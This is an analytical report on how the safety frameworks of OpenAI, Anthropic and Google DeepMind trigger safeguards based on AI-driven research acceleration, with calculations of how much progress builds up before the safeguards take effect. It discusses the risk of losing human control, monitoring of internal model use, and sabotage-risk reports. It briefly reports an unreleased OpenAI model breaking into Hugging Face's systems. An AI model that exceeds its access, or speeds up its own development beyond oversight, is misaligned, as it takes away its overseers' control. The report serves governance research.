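# Why observed AI research acceleration is a lagging trigger for safeguards

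## Safeguards that depend on how fast AI research is going

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which protective measures, or safeguards, it will apply once its models reach certain thresholds. Safeguards range from tighter security around a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) to monitoring the model's behavior and, at the extreme, halting further development. A trigger is the condition that makes a safeguard compulsory once the developer judges that the condition holds. Most triggers concern a dangerous skill, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have triggers that concern the speed of AI research itself, and some of these fire only after the developer's own research has sped up. The speed-up may take months to show in the measurements,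 and by then the developer may be using the faster research to train its next model.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments, under which a company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. These commitments were voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish such frameworks. Each company still writes its own thresholds.

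### Why a faster pace counts as a danger

Developers want faster AI research, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists it alongside biological weapons as a source of severe risk because of the problems it could create for oversight. If AI research sped up greatly, new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than the company's current practices could identify and contain them, including the risk of losing human control over the AI system itself.

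Safety work takes calendar time, which becomes a problem when new models arrive quickly. Suppose a safety study takes three months. If a new generation of models arrives every five months, the researchers may well finish while the model they studied is still the newest. If one arrives every four weeks, about three newer generations will exist by the time they finish. Anthropic has already had a mild form of this problem in biology. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn how much risk its models posed, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because, as Anthropic wrote, such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

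In September 2026 OpenAI warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI systems take on more of it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI added that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people, is not happening today. Anthropic similarly warned investors in its share offering documents that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses its model Claude to speed up its own work, as quoted in Zinner's (2026) newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

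### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Observed acceleration is a measured speed-up in AI progress that has already happened inside a developer. Potential acceleration is the speed-up a model could cause if the developer used it fully. A finished model that nobody has used yet may have high potential acceleration, but it has caused no observed acceleration. The usual unit for both is the speed-up factor, the current pace of progress divided by the pace in some baseline period. A factor of 2x means two years of baseline progress in one year.

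Researcher uplift is the gain in what researchers produce thanks to AI, and it can be far larger than the gain in the pace of research. In a hypothetical project, people's work fills half the calendar time and waiting for training runs fills the other half. If AI makes the people four times as fast, their work takes an eighth of the original schedule while the waiting still takes half, so the project takes 62.5% of its original time. Researcher uplift is 4x, but the speed-up factor is only 1.6x.

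Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips, hires more people or has a good idea. A developer that wants to know how much its models are speeding up its research therefore has to separate out the part of any speed-up that AI assistance caused.

A lagging indicator changes after the thing it should warn of has begun, while a leading indicator changes before. Observed acceleration is a lagging indicator almost by definition. A test of what a model can do may be a leading one, provided the developer runs it before putting the model to work.

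### OpenAI's two levels

In version 2 of its framework, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement one of three Tracked Categories, the capabilities it follows most closely. Self-improvement had previously been part of a wider category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI separated the two because it saw a distinct and potentially irremediable risk of a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track.

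A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' baseline in 2024. This threshold measures researcher uplift, not the pace of progress. OpenAI lists one safeguard for this level, security controls that meet its High standard. A model at the High level in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) for large-scale internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of the model. The self-improvement entry includes neither, even though internal deployment is where a model would speed up research. The framework does list a misalignment report as a potential response for models that are High in any tracked category,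 but it does so under long-range autonomy, a capability OpenAI is still studying. OpenAI treats High as the point by which its investments in safety research, operations and security should be well advanced, so that they are ready for the next level.

That level is Critical, and a model reaches it when it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. A model can meet this threshold in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI labels a "leading indicator", is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second, which it labels a "lagging indicator", is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3 (two of OpenAI's reasoning models), in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies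 a baseline of about twenty weeks. The lagging indicator therefore requires an observed 5x acceleration that is attributable to AI. At four weeks per generation, several months is long enough to develop several generations of models.

Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This applies whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

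Either test is enough on its own, so the lagging indicator matters only when the leading one has failed, meaning that a model has made research five times faster but nobody has yet judged it to be a superhuman research scientist. How likely this is depends on how well people can tell a superhuman research scientist from a very good one, and OpenAI's definition includes no score or benchmark for telling them apart.

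OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, give the same two causes. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra looked as if it might reach Critical in cybersecurity. The rewrite does not seem to have appeared. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing Critical level and linked to the company's April 2025 announcement. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 include no new framework. Unless OpenAI has published one elsewhere, the lagging indicator has not changed since April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*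 of May 2026 still called the document that contains it "the foundation" of the company's approach.

Astra gives some idea of how a trigger based on a test of ability works. Acting on preliminary evidence, OpenAI paused work on the model, stopped about two weeks of deployment-focused training and put its largest planned training run on hold before it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. But new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing, had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, as relayed by Constantin, this was because the company had underestimated what that model could do. A trigger that depends on an estimate of ability can come too late if the estimate is too low.

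Some safeguards don't require an estimate of how fast AI research is going. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, 2026, covers protections from training through deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes those for internal deployment in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At that stage, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. According to the summary, OpenAI requires alignment tests before a model enters this stage and monitors all internal use of models with tools. These measures depend on a model's deployment stage and what it can access, so a delay in measuring the speed of research does not delay them.

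### Anthropic's moving threshold

Anthropic has reworded its trigger more than once. Version 2.1 of its policy, dated March 31, 2025, split the threshold for AI research and development into two (Anthropic, 2026). The first was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the second was the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling, which is roughly the combined growth of computing power and of the efficiency with which developers use it. Because both thresholds were defined by a model's abilities, they concerned potential acceleration. If a model crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to produce an affirmative case, a document identifying the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them.

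The lower threshold proved hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle an ambiguous trigger, since the report did not depend on deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

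Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later and quantified acceleration with the phrase "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities or the amount researchers get done. In version 3.1, of April 2, 2026, Anthropic chose the pace of aggregate capabilities. In the invented project above, the researchers' 4x productivity would easily meet a threshold of doubled productivity, but the project's 1.6x pace would fall short of a doubled rate of progress. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but it made the threshold considerably harder to reach for anyone who had read the phrase as referring to researchers' productivity.

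Version 3.3 followed on May 26, 2026, with changes that lie elsewhere, mainly in the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. As Zinner set out the policy in November 2026, Anthropic can meet its research threshold in two ways. One is a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubled pace of progress that Anthropic must "observe or expect", and it comes with conditions:

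- Anthropic compares the pace with two yardsticks: the progress it thinks it would make if AI contributed little to its research, and the quickest sustained progress it has seen in the absence of such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

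The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met on a forecast, before any doubling shows in its data. On November 10, 2026, the company told investors that it had done so.

The measures tied to Anthropic's trigger are milder than OpenAI's halt. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying conduct by human or AI insiders. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and Risk Reports that outside reviewers examine. One of the planned measures, an automated system that looks for ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards, was in place before the trigger fired. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the system's completion date as October 6, 2026. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes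 more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic reserves the right to pause whenever it sees fit, and has done so. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Mathur reported that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest phase of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident prompted the delay, and Mathur's report does not connect it to the research threshold. The delay is therefore stronger evidence that a developer can postpone its next model than that a trigger of this sort would make it do so.

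### Google DeepMind's "has been used"

Google DeepMind has the most backward-looking wording of the three. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on April 17, 2026, was still the newest edition when Rijo (2026) reviewed it on September 23 in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This requires both past use and an effect on the pace of progress. Google gives no speed-up factor and no equivalent of Anthropic's "or expect". A model that could double the pace of research would not qualify if nobody at Google had used it yet.

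Google pairs its acceleration level with an automation level for a model that "can fully automate" the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The automation level is a demanding test of ability. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, to signal that a model may reach it in the foreseeable future. For the acceleration level, the alert could probably measure only a smaller acceleration that has also already happened.

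Both are Critical Capability Levels, Google's term for points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes mitigating measures. In version 3.1, Google raised the security it recommends for models that cross its weapons, cyber and manipulation levels, but not for models that cross its research levels.

### The argument

Observed acceleration has advantages as a trigger for safeguards. Anthropic found that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models were clearly approaching some of them, but the available tests could not show whether they had passed them. Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that an outside evaluator could at least examine acceleration that had already shown up in Anthropic's data, whereas some of the company's forecasts are not public. A developer that waits for a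 measured speed-up is also less likely to impose burdensome safeguards over a danger that never arrives, but its safeguards may come too late.

A developer's staff start using a new model before that use affects the pace of AI progress. The effect can be measured only later, because a faster trend shows up in models that the faster research has already produced. The developer must then judge that the trigger has been met and put in place the safeguards its framework requires. Unless the developer decides to hold back the next model, its development continues in the meantime and draws on the faster research.

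## The delay from a capable model to safeguards in force, calculated

When a developer's safeguards depend on observed acceleration, six dates separate a capable model from the safeguards:

1. Staff inside the developer can start using the model.
2. Use of the model spreads through the research teams.
3. The pace of AI progress rises.
4. The average pace over the measurement window, which is the stretch of past months the developer looks at, reaches the threshold.
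5. The developer determines that the condition in its framework holds.
6. The safeguards are in force.

How long a capable model takes to spread among researchers depends on how quickly they change their habits. This adds calendar time to the delay, but little extra progress builds up during it because research is still going at roughly its old pace. More builds up once the pace has risen, and simple arithmetic gives a lower limit on how much.

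### The least progress an averaged trigger allows

The following calculation is this report's own. The speed-up factor at time t is s(t), so s(t) = 1 while research runs at its baseline pace. The trigger fires when the average of s(t) over a measurement window of the last W months reaches the threshold θ. The result is measured in months of baseline progress. One such month is the progress the developer would have made in a month at the baseline pace.

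When the trigger fires, the window contains W × θ months of baseline progress, because the total is the average multiplied by the length. At the old pace, the same stretch would have contained only W months. The extra progress is therefore at least

W × θ − W = W(θ − 1) months.

The total speed-up can exceed this minimum, because any speed-up from before the window opened adds to it. The minimum is the same for steep and gentle rises, though a steep rise reaches it sooner.

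Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, defines its threshold, double the rate of progress, as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. This suggests W = 12 and θ = 2, so at least 12 months of extra progress come before Anthropic observes a doubling. But the wording does not clearly require a full year of measurements. It could also describe a rate, which Anthropic could measure over a shorter window. Anthropic can also act on a forecast.

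In Anthropic's illustration, baseline progress triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress would bring a gain of about 81 times (nine times nine) in the same period.

Anthropic's choice of baseline can raise the minimum. Suppose its fastest sustained pace without AI's help, measured over at least three model generations, was 1.25 times its ordinary pace. Doubling that fastest pace would take 2.5 times the ordinary pace, and the minimum would rise from 12 to 18 months of extra progress at the ordinary pace.

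A sudden jump is the easiest case to calculate. If a new model makes research k times as fast overnight, each month adds k − 1 months of extra progress, so the trigger fires after W(θ − 1)/(k − 1) months. With W = 12 and θ = 2, it fires 12 months after a jump to 2x, six months after a jump to 3x and three months after a jump to 5x. An averaged trigger responds faster to a larger acceleration, which is an advantage.

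### A gradual rise

Suppose instead that the true pace, s, climbs evenly from 1x to 3x over 12 months and then stays at 3x. It passes 2x in month 6. The 12-month average reaches 2x only in month 12, because it includes the slow early months, and by then research is running at 3x. If the developer takes two months to decide and three months to install safeguards, the safeguards take effect in month 17, 11 months after the true pace doubled.

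The developer makes 24 months of baseline progress in the first 12 months and 15 more in the next five, or 39 months in all. Only nine of those 39 months of progress come before the true pace passes 2x. If a year of baseline progress is a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's illustration, 39 months is about a 1,260-fold gain. Seventeen months at the old pace would have brought about a 22-fold gain.

The five months for deciding and installing matter more the faster research is going, as they show when added to the sudden jumps:

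| Sudden jump to | Trigger fires after | Baseline progress by then | Safeguards start after | Baseline progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 24 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 3x | 6 months | 18 months | 11 months | 33 months |
| 5x | 3 months | 15 months | 8 months | 40 months |

The jump to 5x sets off the trigger soonest but also brings the most progress before the safeguards start. An instant trigger would reduce that progress by 15 months, while cutting the time from trigger to safeguards from five months to one would reduce it by 20. A developer that expects a sharp acceleration may therefore gain more by preparing its safeguards in advance than by measuring the speed-up sooner.

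With a gradual rise, the length of the window matters more. These are the results for the climb from 1x to 3x, with the same five months for deciding and installing:

| Measurement window | Trigger fires | Safeguards start | Baseline progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 7.5 | month 12.5 | 25.5 months |
| 6 months | month 9 | month 14 | 30 months |
| 12 months | month 12 | month 17 | 39 months |
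| 24 months | month 18 | month 23 | 57 months |

For windows of up to a year, the trigger fires half a window after the true pace passes 2x. A three-month window therefore fires much sooner than a 12-month one, but a single unusual model can set it off. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model might represent six months of progress in two, but cautioned that this could be a fluke. If progress was otherwise normal, a three-month average that included those two months would be 2.3x, enough to set off a 2x trigger. A six-month average would be 1.7x and a 12-month average 1.3x.

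### How long deciding and installing take

The two months for a decision and three for installation are assumptions, but Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some idea of whether they are reasonable. Its August risk report covered the models it had on July 15 and put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagreed in part. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

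Anthropic disclosed its determination on November 10, almost four months after July 15. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the decision took about twice as long as the example assumes. A four-month decision would raise the example's total from 39 months of progress to 45. If the July models had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic may have decided before the measured pace reached 2x, since it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

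Some outsiders reached a conclusion sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The next day, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

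METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, so the date of an observed doubling is very uncertain. If the pace had jumped to 2.8x in October 2025 and held steady, its 12-month average would have reached 2x around May 2026. If it had jumped only to 1.9x, the average would never reach 2x.

The estimates also rose as newer models entered the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, compares METR's figure with those in Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. About six weeks earlier, the card for Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x, and including more unreleased models raised this to about 1.9x. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had finished training three of its unreleased models between July and October. A new model can therefore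 speed up research before anyone adds its scores to the trend.

Anthropic warned in its share offering documents of October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened before, a change Zinner noticed when comparing the versions.

The reporting schedule could add to the delay. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds. If the average pace reaches 2x just after one report's cutoff date, the next report could be half a year away. Anthropic can also decide whether a threshold has been crossed between reports, as it did in November. On November 5, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an analysis of where the company stood against its policy would follow "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly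 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The determination appeared in a filing five days later.

Judging a tested ability can take less time than judging a measured speed-up. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its Astra model, and it designated the model as Critical on September 1, less than a month later. A measured speed-up is harder to establish because several models and many possible causes contribute to it, so the two months in the example seem reasonable.

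Three months for installation may be too short if the developer still has to invent the safeguard. Anthropic took seven and a half months to complete its automated system for finding ways around its weapons safeguards, counting from February 19, 2026, when it set the goal, and it finished ahead of schedule. If installation took that long in the example, the developer would make 52.5 months of baseline progress before the safeguards started. Anthropic completed its own system before its determination, so the work added no delay.

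OpenAI will also begin work on safeguards before making a formal determination if a system appears likely to cross a threshold. Its response to a Critical model is to halt further development, which requires almost no setup. In the example, a developer that halted as soon as it had decided would stop in month 14, after the equivalent of 30 months of baseline progress.

Even with early preparation, the safeguards may not be ready. Anthropic warned investors that AI could speed up its research faster than the company could develop, test and introduce suitable safety and security measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The policy lists measures for this threshold but gives no deadline for them. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It must first judge that this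 would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

Twenty days after Anthropic disclosed its determination, Amodei announced that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days. A wait at the start of the sequence gives the developer time to test the model and prepare safeguards before research speeds up. Ninety days would cover the whole installation time in the example, but 14 days would cover less than a sixth of it.

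### OpenAI's lagging indicator

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a 5x pace (a new generation every four weeks) sustained for several months, rather than an average. If "several" means three to six, the developer produces about three to six generations in that time. This is 15 to 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace, or 12 to 24 months more than the developer would have made without the speedup.

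Anthropic's threshold, measured over a 12-month window, also requires at least twelve extra months of progress, so the trigger with the higher speed-up factor does not always fire later. After an overnight jump to 5x, both could fire in three months. Their timing differs more when the pace rises gradually, because months at 3x or 4x raise Anthropic's average but do not count toward OpenAI's indicator.

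Suppose the pace of progress climbs evenly from 1x to 5x over a year and then stays there. Its 12-month average reaches 2x after about eight and a half months, when the developer has made 20.5 months of baseline progress. OpenAI's indicator fires after 15 to 18 months, when the developer has made 51 to 66 months of baseline progress. If the pace levels off at 4x instead, the indicator never fires.

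A May 2026 LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both of OpenAI's tests for a Critical model are met too late. It estimates that the indicator's lag allows roughly three years' worth of progress, assuming that "several months" means six, that the pace jumps straight from 1x to 5x and that it rises no further. Those assumptions give 30 months, so the estimate is half a year too high. The post also calls six months a charitable reading, but three months would be more charitable to OpenAI and would give only 15 months of progress.

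The assumptions about the pace favor OpenAI, as the post points out. If the climb from 1x to 5x took two months, it would add six months of progress and bring the total to exactly three years. The post forecasts that the pace will keep rising quickly to 10x or 20x. If it rose evenly from 5x to 10x over the six months, the developer would make 45 months of progress. Three years is a fair estimate if "several" means six months, but it is too high if OpenAI would act after three months.

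The post's argument against the leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is less convincing. The post rejects this test because a model that passes can already do AI research better than the best humans. But OpenAI could test a model before its researchers start using it, and halt before the model speeds up any research. The test would still come too late for security, since a thief could already steal the model. It would also fail if nobody recognized the ability until the model was in use. The post proposes replacing OpenAI's tests with a limit on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

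### When waiting costs little

Theleap in progress during a delay depends on how fast research is going. A five-month delay allows ten months of extra progress at 3x the old pace, but only two and a half at 1.5x. The acceleration may also fade. If research ran at 2x for a year and then returned to its old pace, the developer would gain 12 extra months of progress, and safeguards that arrived in month 17 would come after the acceleration had ended. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would cause such a slowdown at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express.

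Extra progress also does not necessarily cause harm. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which can still be useful if it comes some months late. How many months of delay are acceptable depends on how far the threshold is from the danger and whether the pace of progress is still rising.

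If the pace levels off at 1.9x, the average would never reach 2 and the trigger would never fire, yet the developer would gain almost 11 months of extra progress every year, or four and a half years' worth over five years. A developer could address this by setting a limit on the total extra progress since a fixed date, as well as on the average pace.

Waiting for a sustained acceleration does prevent false alarms. A developer may finish two models within a few weeks of each other despite starting them months apart, which could look like a sudden 5x pace. Requiring the pace to last several months would rule out most such coincidences. OpenAI has good reason to want this requirement, because a false reading could make it halt development.

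Anthropic's planned measures are mostly record-keeping, monitoring and security research, which would do much less damage if the acceleration turned out not to be real. It could therefore accept more false alarms in return for an earlier warning. But if its threshold requires a full year of measurements, its window is at least twice as long as OpenAI's.

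## How long a capable model takes to speed up research

In the earlier example of a gradual rise, the pace of research took 12 months to climb from 1x to 3x. The length of such a climb depends on the adoption lag, which is the time between a model becoming available inside a developer and having its full effect on research there. Figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI on how their staff use AI suggest that this lag has shrunk from more than a year to months, and perhaps to weeks for some kinds of work.

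### From access to a new way of working

A developer can give its staff access to a model almost immediately, before customers get it. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to the company's Mythos Preview model separately from its release, and by March 2026 employees had used the model enough to estimate how much it helped them. But a developer may also hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra in August.

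Researchers also need tools that let the model act. The number of lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day stayed steady from 2021 to 2024, even though chatbots had been able to write short snippets for them since 2023. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions into a text editor. It rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Models and tools improved at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the tools.

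Staff then have to learn which work they can hand over, and experience with an old model can delay their use of a new one. In the year before Anthropic published these figures, its employees corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, according to another copy of Claude that judged the sessions. An engineer who stopped delegating such tasks in late 2025, when Claude failed at most of them, would have had to try again to discover the change.

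Next, researchers' work changes. A researcher may start several agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and check their output instead of writing code. Colleagues' work changes too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and used the time to improve its systems.

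Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before engineers merge it. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's existing checks had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition, but the result does not show that it could replace human review.

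Some parts of research stay slow even with a capable model. Experiments need computing power, training runs take time, and people have to decide which ideas are worth that computing power and time. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, very little of what coding agents write is high-level planning.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher went wrong and took a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A judge, again a copy of Claude, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may be able to help researchers avoid some mistakes, but the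 test gives little reason to let it make the decisions that good researchers already make well.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. Anthropic applies it to its own organization. If AI helps with a share p of the original working time and makes that share k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

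1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

In the earlier hypothetical project, people's work took up half the time, and making it four times as fast gave an overall speed-up of only 1.6x. Making it ten times as fast would give 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8x. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

| Share of work AI helps with | That share goes 4x as fast | 10x as fast | 100x as fast |
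|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 75% | 2.3x | 3.1x | 3.9x |
| 90% | 3.1x | 5.3x | 9.2x |

If AI already speeds up half of a developer's work tenfold, speeding up that same half a hundredfold would add very little to the overall pace. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work would nearly triple the overall pace. Adoption lag is largely the time AI takes to spread to more of the work.

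Steady adoption can also produce a sudden acceleration. Suppose a model makes tasks ten times as fast, and its share of the work rises steadily from zero to 90% over nine months. The overall pace of research takes about five and a half months to reach 2x, then climbs to 5.3x by the end of month 9. The average pace over the past 12 months is then only about 1.8x, so a trigger that requires a 12-month average of 2x would not yet have fired.

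The formula is too simple because it treats research as a fixed list of tasks that people do one after another. A researcher can start a second project while waiting for the first, or switch to questions that AI can help with more. AI may also shorten the waiting. With each model release, Anthropic tests how much the new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that these results don't show how much real training would speed up, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. But if even a small part of the gain carried over to large experiments, it would ease one of the main bottlenecks in research.

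### What Anthropic measures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged to production, up from low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding tool Claude Code as a research preview. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

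These figures measure adoption better than they measure research speed. The rise took about 15 months, but Anthropic introduced several better models during that time, so any single model may have taken less time to spread. The share is also so close to its 100% limit that it can barely grow, even if research speeds up a great deal.

*Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) reports an earlier survey in which 132 engineers and researchers said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year before. This is a broader measure than the share of code Claude writes, because someone can use Claude for a task without letting it write most of the code.

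Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code without accounting for their quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, published a model on LessWrong of what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift. The discussion of his post considers engineers who originally spent half their time on work other than coding. If every line of code still requires the same amount of that other work, their code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Under the same assumption, an eightfold rise is possible only if the other work originally took no more than an eighth of their time. If it took more, AI must have sped up the other work too, or engineers must be producing code that needs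 less of it.

Anthropic gives an example of code that its engineers would probably not have written without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may well be valuable, but they did not save Anthropic four years, because it probably would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

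In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI on the same kinds of projects. The median estimate was about 4x, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated an average gain of around 12x in October, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

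Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls, people put little effort into them, and an individual's gain is not the same as a company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and question framing.

A 12x gain for individuals would still be consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Under Amdahl's law, a 12x gain on about 55% of the work would double the overall pace. The polls may overstate individual gains, but the gap between 12x and 2x does not prove that they do.

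### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a more direct measure of how far AI has spread through its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three kinds of measurement that could give the public a view of AI development. The other two cover how agents are overseen and how computing power is allocated.

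The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

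To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sorted these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how people at Anthropic do each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels.

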